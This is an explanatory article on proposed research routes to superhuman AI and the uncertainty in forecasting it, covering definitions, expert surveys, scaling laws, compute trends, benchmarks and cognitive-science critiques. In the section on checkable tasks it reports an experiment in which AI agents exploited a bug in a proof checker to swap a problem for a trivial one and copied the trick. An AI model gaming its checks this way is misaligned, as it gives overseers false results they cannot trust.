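# Research routes to machine intelligence far beyond human level, and the uncertainty over when it will arrive

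## What "far beyond human level" means and which research routes have been proposed

Superintelligence is the usual name for a still hypothetical machine that thinks far better than people in nearly every field. The idea is almost as old as artificial intelligence (AI). In 1955 four researchers in the United States proposed a summer project based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and within ten years others were writing about machines that would far surpass human intelligence. For decades afterwards most of the field worked on narrower problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that human-level machines are now a concrete target for the coming decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

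Researchers disagree about which line of work could take machines far beyond human level, and when this might happen. Both disagreements arise partly because people have different kinds of machines in mind.

### Three targets

The most modest target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defines as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system could meet this definition and still be worse than the best people in every profession. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because experts associate older ones with particular camps. In hindsight, they thought they should have specified whether "most" refers to professions or to the people who work in them.

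Later surveys kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the tasks, not whether they would be adopted. The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes a single 2023 survey using the strict definition in its summary and Müller and Bostrom's looser one in a later chapter. Language models drafted most of the review's text. The 2023 survey also shows how much wording can change a forecast. Its median answer was 2047 for machines that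 outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The difference in meaning hardly justifies a 69-year gap, since an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that at least matches a typical person across a very broad range of cognitive tasks, meaning work with information rather than physical work. Such a system could plan a household budget, learn an unfamiliar board game from its rules and summarise a court judgment, each about as well as an average adult. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets it at human performance on "all or almost all" of them. OpenAI's charter refers instead to most economically valuable work, which again brings AGI close to HLMI. Current models already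 beat people at many things, so the first AGI would be superhuman at some tasks from the start, and its weakest abilities would determine when it qualified.

The standard definition of the third target, superintelligence, is Bostrom's: an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it does only one thing. The definition does not specify which humans the machine has to beat. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about superintelligence, they asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, so the machine would have to beat even the best individual, but not in every profession.

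Genewein and colleagues, in a report first published in June 2026 and since revised, set a stricter standard for what they call artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their summary describes a system that outperforms groups of thousands of human experts who work for years. The body of the report raises the standard to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because newer tools make people more capable, and without a cut-off they could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

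To give these levels some footing, the report borrows a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its authors, published in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments get more weight. Nobody can compute this sum, but it is used to support the claim that intelligence forms a continuum, with ASI well above AGI.

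On a natural reading, a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but not DeepMind's. This would happen if it out-thought every living physicist, lawyer and engineer but could not match what thirty thousand of them achieve together in a decade. A forecast for superintelligence in DeepMind's sense should therefore fall later than one in Bostrom's, or at least no earlier. Nobody could run the comparison with thirty thousand experts, and DeepMind's paper lists measuring general ability above human level as an unsolved problem.

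### Terms for the routes

Nearly all current AI comes from machine learning, in which a system gets its behaviour from data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that users have marked as junk. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are neural networks, which consist of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections. The models learn to predict text and then usually get further training on tasks and feedback. Some of that further training is reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. For example, a program can learn Go this way by playing against itself and scoring a point for each win.

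All of this uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a system. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. They estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for the computing power a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this estimate conservative and warn that the errors in the factors multiply too.

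Developers use scaling laws to estimate the effect of more compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. If the error shrinks by a steady proportion with each tenfold increase in compute across a series of small models, developers can use the formula to estimate the error of a model too expensive to build yet. The formula does not predict how much a lower error will improve useful ability.

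Other terms come from comparing machines with people. Cognitive science studies how minds perceive, learn, remember and reason, and draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computing. One of its classic questions is how toddlers learn a word after hearing it once or twice. This is an example of high sample efficiency, which means needing little experience to reach a given level of skill. A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. For example, a person carrying a full cup upstairs uses one to predict when it might spill.

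Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. In the version Bostrom described in The Conversation, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices through microscopes. Software would then trace the connections between neurons, and a supercomputer would run the resulting map together with models of each type of neuron.

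Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. A model might find a more efficient way to train its successor, which then improves the training method again. One measure of how close AI is to doing such work is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it could be expected to succeed about half the time on software tasks of that length.

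### What researchers named in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom put the question of routes to researchers directly. They wrote to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43 of 88 replied)
- participants of two conferences on AGI and its impacts in Oxford in 2012 (72 of 111)
- members of the Greek association for AI (26 of about 250)
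- the 100 most cited living authors in the field (29 of 100)

In total, 170 of 549 people replied (31%), though anyone in two groups is counted in both. The AGI participants, who had the highest response rate and were already committed to the goal, supplied 42% of the replies.

The first question asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI and allowed several answers.

| Research approach | Share of replies |
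|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Other methods that somebody already knows | 23.7% |
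| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method will contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

(An integrated cognitive architecture joins memory, perception, reasoning and other faculties in one design. Computational neuroscience studies the brain as a computing system.)

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose between four and five options. Cognitive science came first because just under half thought it would help, which doesn't mean they expected it to be the route that succeeds. The options also differ in kind, as they include a discipline, a type of hardware and a type of program, and nobody had to choose between them. Müller and Bostrom call the list "an eclectic mix" and attach little significance to the particular options. They included the question partly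 to make people think about what HLMI involves before naming a year.

Some answers look careless. About 30 people ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only 7 ticked "never" on the next question, which asked when HLMI would have an even chance of existing.

Among the AGI participants, 46% selected whole brain emulation, compared with 0% of the most cited authors, so the overall figure of 29.0% represents neither group well. The survey found no other significant difference between groups, and no relevant correlation between the routes people preferred and the dates they predicted. One possibility considered was that believers in embodied systems (machines with bodies that act in the world) would expect a longer wait. The results give no support to the idea that a researcher's favourite method explains an early or late date. However, the survey reports no coefficients, and a sample of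 this size, with so many routes selected per person, could easily hide a moderate link.

The views of the majority who did not answer the questionnaire are harder to judge. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents to reply, and three did. Their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to be conclusive.

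### How a forecast of the date is stated

A forecast of this kind spreads probability over years, and the usual method is to ask for three points on the spread. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability that HLMI would exist. Someone who answers 2035, 2050 and 2100 puts a 10% probability on dates before 2035 and leaves 10% for dates after 2100 or for never. The 50% year is that person's median forecast, and a group's median forecast is the 50% year of its middle member. If five people give 50% years of 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2300, the median is 2045 but the mean is 2094, because one very late answer raises the mean. Very late answers had the same effect in the survey, where the median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

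Most such forecasts are conditional. Respondents to this survey were asked to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2040 on that assumption and also sees a 20% chance of a war or other disaster that would stop the work. Her unconditional estimate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so quoting her 2040 date without the condition overstates her confidence.

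Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the 50% dates, but 28 people (16.5% of all replies) answered "never" at the 90% level, so the published 90% dates are earlier than they would be with those answers included.

For some questions, forecasters instead estimate the probability that something will happen within a fixed period. The survey's median answers for the step from HLMI to superintelligence were 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30. A date may also refer to the first working system, its wide use or its effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

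### The positions today

Bostrom's list of routes in The Conversation was wider than the present debate. It included designing machine intelligence mathematically from first principles, searching for it by brute force with genetic algorithms, and improving human minds so that abler people would build the machines. He thought several paths should eventually succeed and that nobody knew which would be first. Genewein and colleagues start from AGI and list four pathways beyond it, including recursive improvement.

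Researchers hold six main positions on whether and how AI will get far beyond human level. Some think larger learned systems, trained with more data and compute, will be enough. Many cognitive scientists think machines also need principles that human minds rely on and that these systems have not learned from their training data. Other researchers want machines to build world models and learn from their own experience, whereas language models learn mostly from what people have written. Advocates of whole brain emulation would copy the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists. Others expect AI itself to do the research that takes it beyond human level. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed ranked this prospect among the most severe and urgent risks from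 AI. Sceptics think no known route will get there soon, or at all.

These positions overlap, and someone who favors scaling may also expect AI to take over the research. The old questionnaire didn't cover them well. It had no option for reinforcement learning or for AI that does AI research, and it split the scaling view into three items (neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets), each of which got between 35% and 40%. The lead of cognitive science in 2013 is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers at the time would have expected scaling to fail.

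## The view that larger learned systems will be enough

Researchers who expect scaling to be enough usually start from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), who helped found modern reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the falling price of computation. During a typical research project the price hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. Over a slightly longer period computation gets much cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it performs better.

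His examples come from four areas. Most chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching deeply through a huge number of possible moves. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and neural networks later took this further. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes that programmers had specified, whereas modern networks learn from data what to look for. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge does lasting harm because it complicates a system and leaves it less able to use extra computation. He would build in only general methods for finding structure, above all search and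 learning.

Four cases chosen by an advocate can't establish a law, and the vision example fits less well than the others because, as Sutton acknowledges, modern networks keep convolution, a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the big gains came from heuristics and learned estimates that shrink the search. So the history favours methods that use computation well, but somebody still has to find them. It also supports language models less directly than people often assume, because Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can", while a language model starts from what people have already discovered and written down.

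### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's essay contains no numbers. The best-known ones come from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

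- $L$ is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that gives the correct token a higher probability has a lower loss.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network.
- $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text.
- $E$ is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee".
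- $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants for the error due to limited size. $A$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for the error due to limited training text.

The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The team's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

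$$L \approx 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 1.94 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, because each token requires about two operations per parameter for the prediction and four more for the adjustment. A developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute who splits it evenly would multiply both size and data by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. The model would have 221 billion parameters and be trained on 4.4 trillion tokens, and its loss would be $1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118$, or about 1.86. Ten times the compute removes a little under a third of the error above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes a similar share of what remains.

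The even split was the paper's main practical finding. Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their alternative by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and used about the same compute, yet it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The two models also differed in some training details, but the formula does predict a higher loss for Gopher, at about 1.99.

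The constants were less sound. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The new constants give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, while the original constants implied about 70.

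| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Floor ($E$) | no limit | no limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

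The re-estimate strengthens the advice to split compute evenly, but it also raises the estimated minimum error, so further scaling has less error left to remove. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the advice holds up because the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. The ratio minimises error for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more text than the rule advises because small models are cheaper to run.

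In tests described in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones widened. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the size of each adjustment. No law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256. Poor tuning may therefore explain some reported failures of scaling laws. Sarma and colleagues still count these laws among the few informative inputs to AI forecasts.

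### Why a lower error does not reveal which abilities will appear

A developer who expects the loss to fall from 1.94 to 1.86 still doesn't know what the new model will be able to do. One difficulty, which *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) addresses, is that the loss averages all tokens with equal weight. A single digit may decide whether the written solution to a sum is right, but it counts no more than the word "therefore". Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on MMLU overall, but it got 32% of the college mathematics questions right against Gopher's 37%, and did slightly worse in formal logic. Gaps of that size could be due to chance, but the formula for the loss gives no way to predict scores in individual subjects.

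The way a test is scored can also make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get all of them right to earn any marks. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some of the apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of scoring.

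*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as prediction error fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse or showed no clear trend. Patterns could differ between studies even on the same test. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose smoothly in one study and fluctuated in another. The models in one of the two collections had at most 1 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about today's largest systems.

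Under controlled conditions, however, accuracy often follows a power law in training compute, according to work reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody could have named those abilities beforehand. This fits the scaling view fairly well, because the view depends on abilities continuing to appear as loss falls. Knowing in advance which abilities will appear would be useful but isn't essential.

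### Training on checkable tasks and longer answers

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more.

Much of this reinforcement learning uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, and the program compares each final answer with the known one. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests. Correct answers earn the reward, and the process repeats with new problems. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade the attempts, so developers can use extra compute to give the model more practice. The model gets no reward to learn from on a problem it never solves, so developers need a steady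 supply of hard problems that it can sometimes solve.

Developers also use more computation while the model answers. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or make many attempts and keep the best. If it solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. This helps only if a person or program can recognise the successful attempt, which is another reason progress on checkable tasks has been so fast.

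Training a model and giving it more time to answer can reinforce each other. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, searched ahead for better moves than its network would have picked unaided. It then trained the network on those moves, which made the next search stronger. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly by training on their own best answers. One consequence of these methods is that pretraining compute is now a weaker guide to ability. *Prescriptive Scaling* cites studies in which models with similar training compute performed very differently because of what developers did after pretraining.

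### How fast effective compute is growing

The three factors behind DeepMind's estimate of roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute come from trends of different lengths. The hardware factor of 1.5 has held for six decades, while the spending factor of 2.5 is based on only one decade. The algorithms factor of 3 comes partly from image recognition, where researchers measured how much less compute it now takes to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. A more recent estimate puts the algorithms factor at 6, which would double the total.

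MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a higher figure of more than thirtyfold a year. They multiply growth in training compute (4.5) by progress in algorithms (3) and improvements after pretraining (3). The last factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Over five years, thirtyfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by about 24 million, compared with 100,000 for tenfold growth, so including the extra factor can change a forecast greatly.

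Neither figure measures growth in capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will make capability grow exponentially or closer to linearly.

### Results to late 2026

Individual benchmarks can't settle that question, because once models reach the top score, the test can't measure further improvement. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so older and newer models can be compared even if they took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for its GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year over the first period and 16 over the second.

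If effective compute grew about tenfold a year over the same period, each tenfold increase added roughly 10 to 16 points. That looks closer to a straight line than to an explosion. But the size of a point is a convention of the index, so 16 points could mean a small or a very large change in what a system can do.

Progress in mathematics has been much more dramatic. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unusually hard math problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

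The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved all the others would have scored 58%, not 5%.

The latest revision of Genewein and colleagues' report lists results outside benchmarks, including an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations (which describe fluid flow), hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A computer has checked the proofs in many of the manuscripts. OpenAI warns that the unchecked ones could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths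 papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

These results are strong evidence that the current approach hasn't stalled, but weaker evidence that size alone is responsible for the gains. The systems also had reinforcement learning, better data and more time to answer, and none of the scores shows how much each factor contributed.

### Whether data, power and money will last

Genewein and colleagues make the boldest argument for scaling. They imagine that developers build one human-level system, then use more compute to run millions or billions of copies at many times human speed. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. On this argument, the main uncertainty once AGI exists is whether the inputs can keep growing for long enough.

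Text is the input most likely to run short. If raw training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, an even split requires twice as much text every year and about a thousand times as much after ten. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times Chinchilla's supply. Genewein and colleagues cite a forecast that high-quality text will run out later this decade. The formula shows what this would cost. With the text fixed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and the 2022 constants, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 1.85, slightly better than the 1.86 that ten times the compute gives when text grows too. (The formula assumes that the model sees each token about once, so repeated reading might help a little.)

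Supporters of scaling answer that models can generate their own data. Models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse. Results are better when the output has been improved by search or carefully selected, or when the data comes from simulated environments in which an agent can practise indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues think such methods could keep the shortage from stopping progress, though it would still slow it. This argument is most convincing where a program or simulator can be used to separate good data from bad.

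Supplies of power and equipment are harder to expand than supplies of text. If the energy efficiency of chips improved by 1.5 times a year, in line with their price, and spending grew by 2.5 times a year, electricity use would also grow by 2.5 times a year. After five years, the successors to a one-gigawatt installation, which draws about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, would draw nearly 100 gigawatts. Chips also sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips, and this waste can grow with the size of the system. Genewein and colleagues point to new power plants, vast data centres and more efficient designs as ways around these limits. Such measures could keep the trend going until about 2030, but they cite no evidence that it could last for decades.

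The cost grows just as quickly. At 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $1 billion now would spend about $98 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten. Revenue from AI might pay for some of this increase, but hardly for ten years of it. Supporters of scaling can answer that progress would slow but not stop if spending stopped growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year ($1.5 \times 3$), so a tenfold gain would take about 18 months instead of the current 12.

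That answer ignores the cost of finding better algorithms. *Small-Scale Experiments* notes that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run. If budgets stopped growing, researchers would have fewer new experiments to learn from, and the factor of 3 would probably fall. How far it would fall is unknown, and much of the disagreement about scaling after 2030 depends on it.

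### Whether checkable tasks are a special case

Some prominent researchers doubt the approach would be enough even with unlimited resources. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work helped make the case for scale, says the field has returned to an age of research. The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods need further ingredients, such as continual learning, to reach AGI. They think developers might add these to existing systems step by step. Someone who counts such additions as part of scaling can accept the consensus and still believe scaling will be enough,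 but that broader definition makes the view harder to refute.

A more specific objection is that progress has been fastest on tasks whose results can be readily checked. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, a proof checker can verify a formal proof, and tests can show whether a translated program works. The same is true of Sutton's examples, since a game has a winner and a transcript can be compared with what the speaker said. Many things people want from a superintelligence are harder to check. No program can immediately determine whether a company strategy is wise or a new theory of depression is right. The Epoch Capabilities Index is of limited help in measuring progress on such tasks, because it consists of benchmarks and every benchmark needs some way of marking answers.

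Proponents usually reply that much valuable work can be checked, including most of mathematics and much of software engineering. They add that habits a model learns on this work, such as breaking a problem into steps and looking for its own mistakes, may carry over to questions whose answers can't be checked. Such transfer is plausible, but high scores on checkable tests can't demonstrate it.

Even a formal proof checker can have bugs that AI agents exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which the researchers take as a sign that AI could help to police its own tests. They also suggest broader goals, such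 as general scientific progress, which would be harder to game. But feedback on a scientific theory is rare and slow, whereas a model practising mathematics can have its answers marked within seconds.

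## The view that machines need principles from cognitive science

People learn a lot from rare and slow feedback. A child who has seen a few hairbrushes can recognise others, even though nobody tells her whether her guesses are right. Many cognitive scientists think machines need the principles behind this kind of learning, and that extra data and compute are a poor substitute.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) set out the best-known version of this view. They distinguish learning to find patterns that predict the right answer from learning to build a model of what causes the things a learner observes, which the learner can then use to explain them, imagine alternatives and plan. They think human learning is mostly model building, and they list the ingredients that make it fast. They take no position on whether these ingredients are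 innate, and a machine could have them from the start or learn them, as long as it ends up using them.

### The proposed ingredients

Intuitive physics is the everyday grasp of how objects behave. When a ball rolls behind a sofa, a toddler looks for it at the far end. By the age of two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to keep existing, to move along smooth paths, to hold together and not to pass through each other. At about six months they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to get through a barrier. By their first birthday they know something about support, containment and collisions. (Researchers infer much of this from how long infants look at an event, since they tend to look longer at things that should be impossible.)

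Lake and colleagues favour the hypothesis that people run rough mental simulations, much like the software that moves objects in a video game. Such simulations closely predict adults' judgments of whether a tower of wooden blocks will fall. They can also handle new questions, such as what would happen if the blocks were made of lead or someone knocked the table. PhysNet, a neural network from Facebook, needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes to learn whether towers of two to four blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs and beat them on computer-generated images, but it could answer only that question.

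Intuitive psychology is the ability to explain what others do by what they want and believe. If a man at his front door pats his pockets, an onlooker guesses that he wants his keys. Infants who can't yet speak expect people to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. At about three months, they begin to distinguish someone who hinders others from someone neutral. A simple rule, such as "blocking someone is bad", would explain some of this. But the rule fails if someone is reaching for a box that contains something dangerous, because blocking him then helps him. Lake and colleagues prefer an account in which an observer asks which goals and beliefs would make an action sensible, so the same reasoning covers both cases.

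Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. Someone who knows about wheels, platforms and handlebars can understand a new two-wheeled vehicle after seeing one. The developmental evidence for compositionality is less direct. From the time they start to speak until the end of high school, children learn nine or ten new words a day, often from very few examples. Reusing parts of concepts they already have would help explain this, though other explanations are possible.

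A causal model represents how things come about. Wood and banknotes both burn, but people associate "flammable" more closely with wood because burning is relevant to how they use wood. Experiments show that children look for evidence that would distinguish between competing explanations and isolate one factor at a time. Adults classify new examples differently when they know how a category's features cause one another.

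Learning to learn means that practice on some tasks speeds up learning on related ones, as when an experienced card player picks up a new game in one round. The psychologist Harry Harlow introduced the term in 1949. Similarly, once toddlers have learned enough names for objects, they tend to assume that a new name applies to things of the same shape, which makes the next name easier to learn.

Lake and colleagues use the Atari game Frostbite to show how a learner without these ingredients falls short. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and birds. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which learned from the pixels and the score by reinforcement learning, practised for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional player achieved after two hours of practice. Later versions reached up to 96%, but one of them played hardly better than at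 random after its first two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes of practice.

A reviewer objected that people bring years of other experience to the game, while the network starts with none. The authors agreed and said this was their point. But the comparison can't separate the human advantage due to the proposed ingredients from the advantage due to experience that a network could also have. Their variations on the game are more revealing. A person can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little, whereas the network would need retraining. In both comparisons, the network learned one game from scratch, and developers no longer build general systems that way.

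### Bayesian Program Learning

The most complete test of these ideas used handwriting. In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that includes recordings of the pen strokes. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The model can invent a character and draw it in four steps:

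1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many smaller movements each stroke contains, according to how common these numbers are in characters it has studied.
2. It picks the movements from a library that it learned from the same characters. Each choice depends on the previous one, because some movements tend to follow others.
3. It gives the movements a size and shape. It then starts each stroke at the beginning, at the end or partway along an earlier one, or separately from them all.
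4. It draws an example with slight variations, as a hand would. The strokes wobble, the whole character may stretch or tilt, and a model of ink turns the result into black and white pixels.

For a single image, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\, P(\theta \mid \psi)\, P(I \mid \theta)$$

Here $\psi$ is the program for the character, $\theta$ is one drawing of it and $I$ is the image. The prior $P(\psi)$ measures how plausible the program is before the image is taken into account. $P(\theta \mid \psi)$ measures how likely the program is to produce that drawing, and $P(I \mid \theta)$ measures how well the drawing accounts for the pixels.

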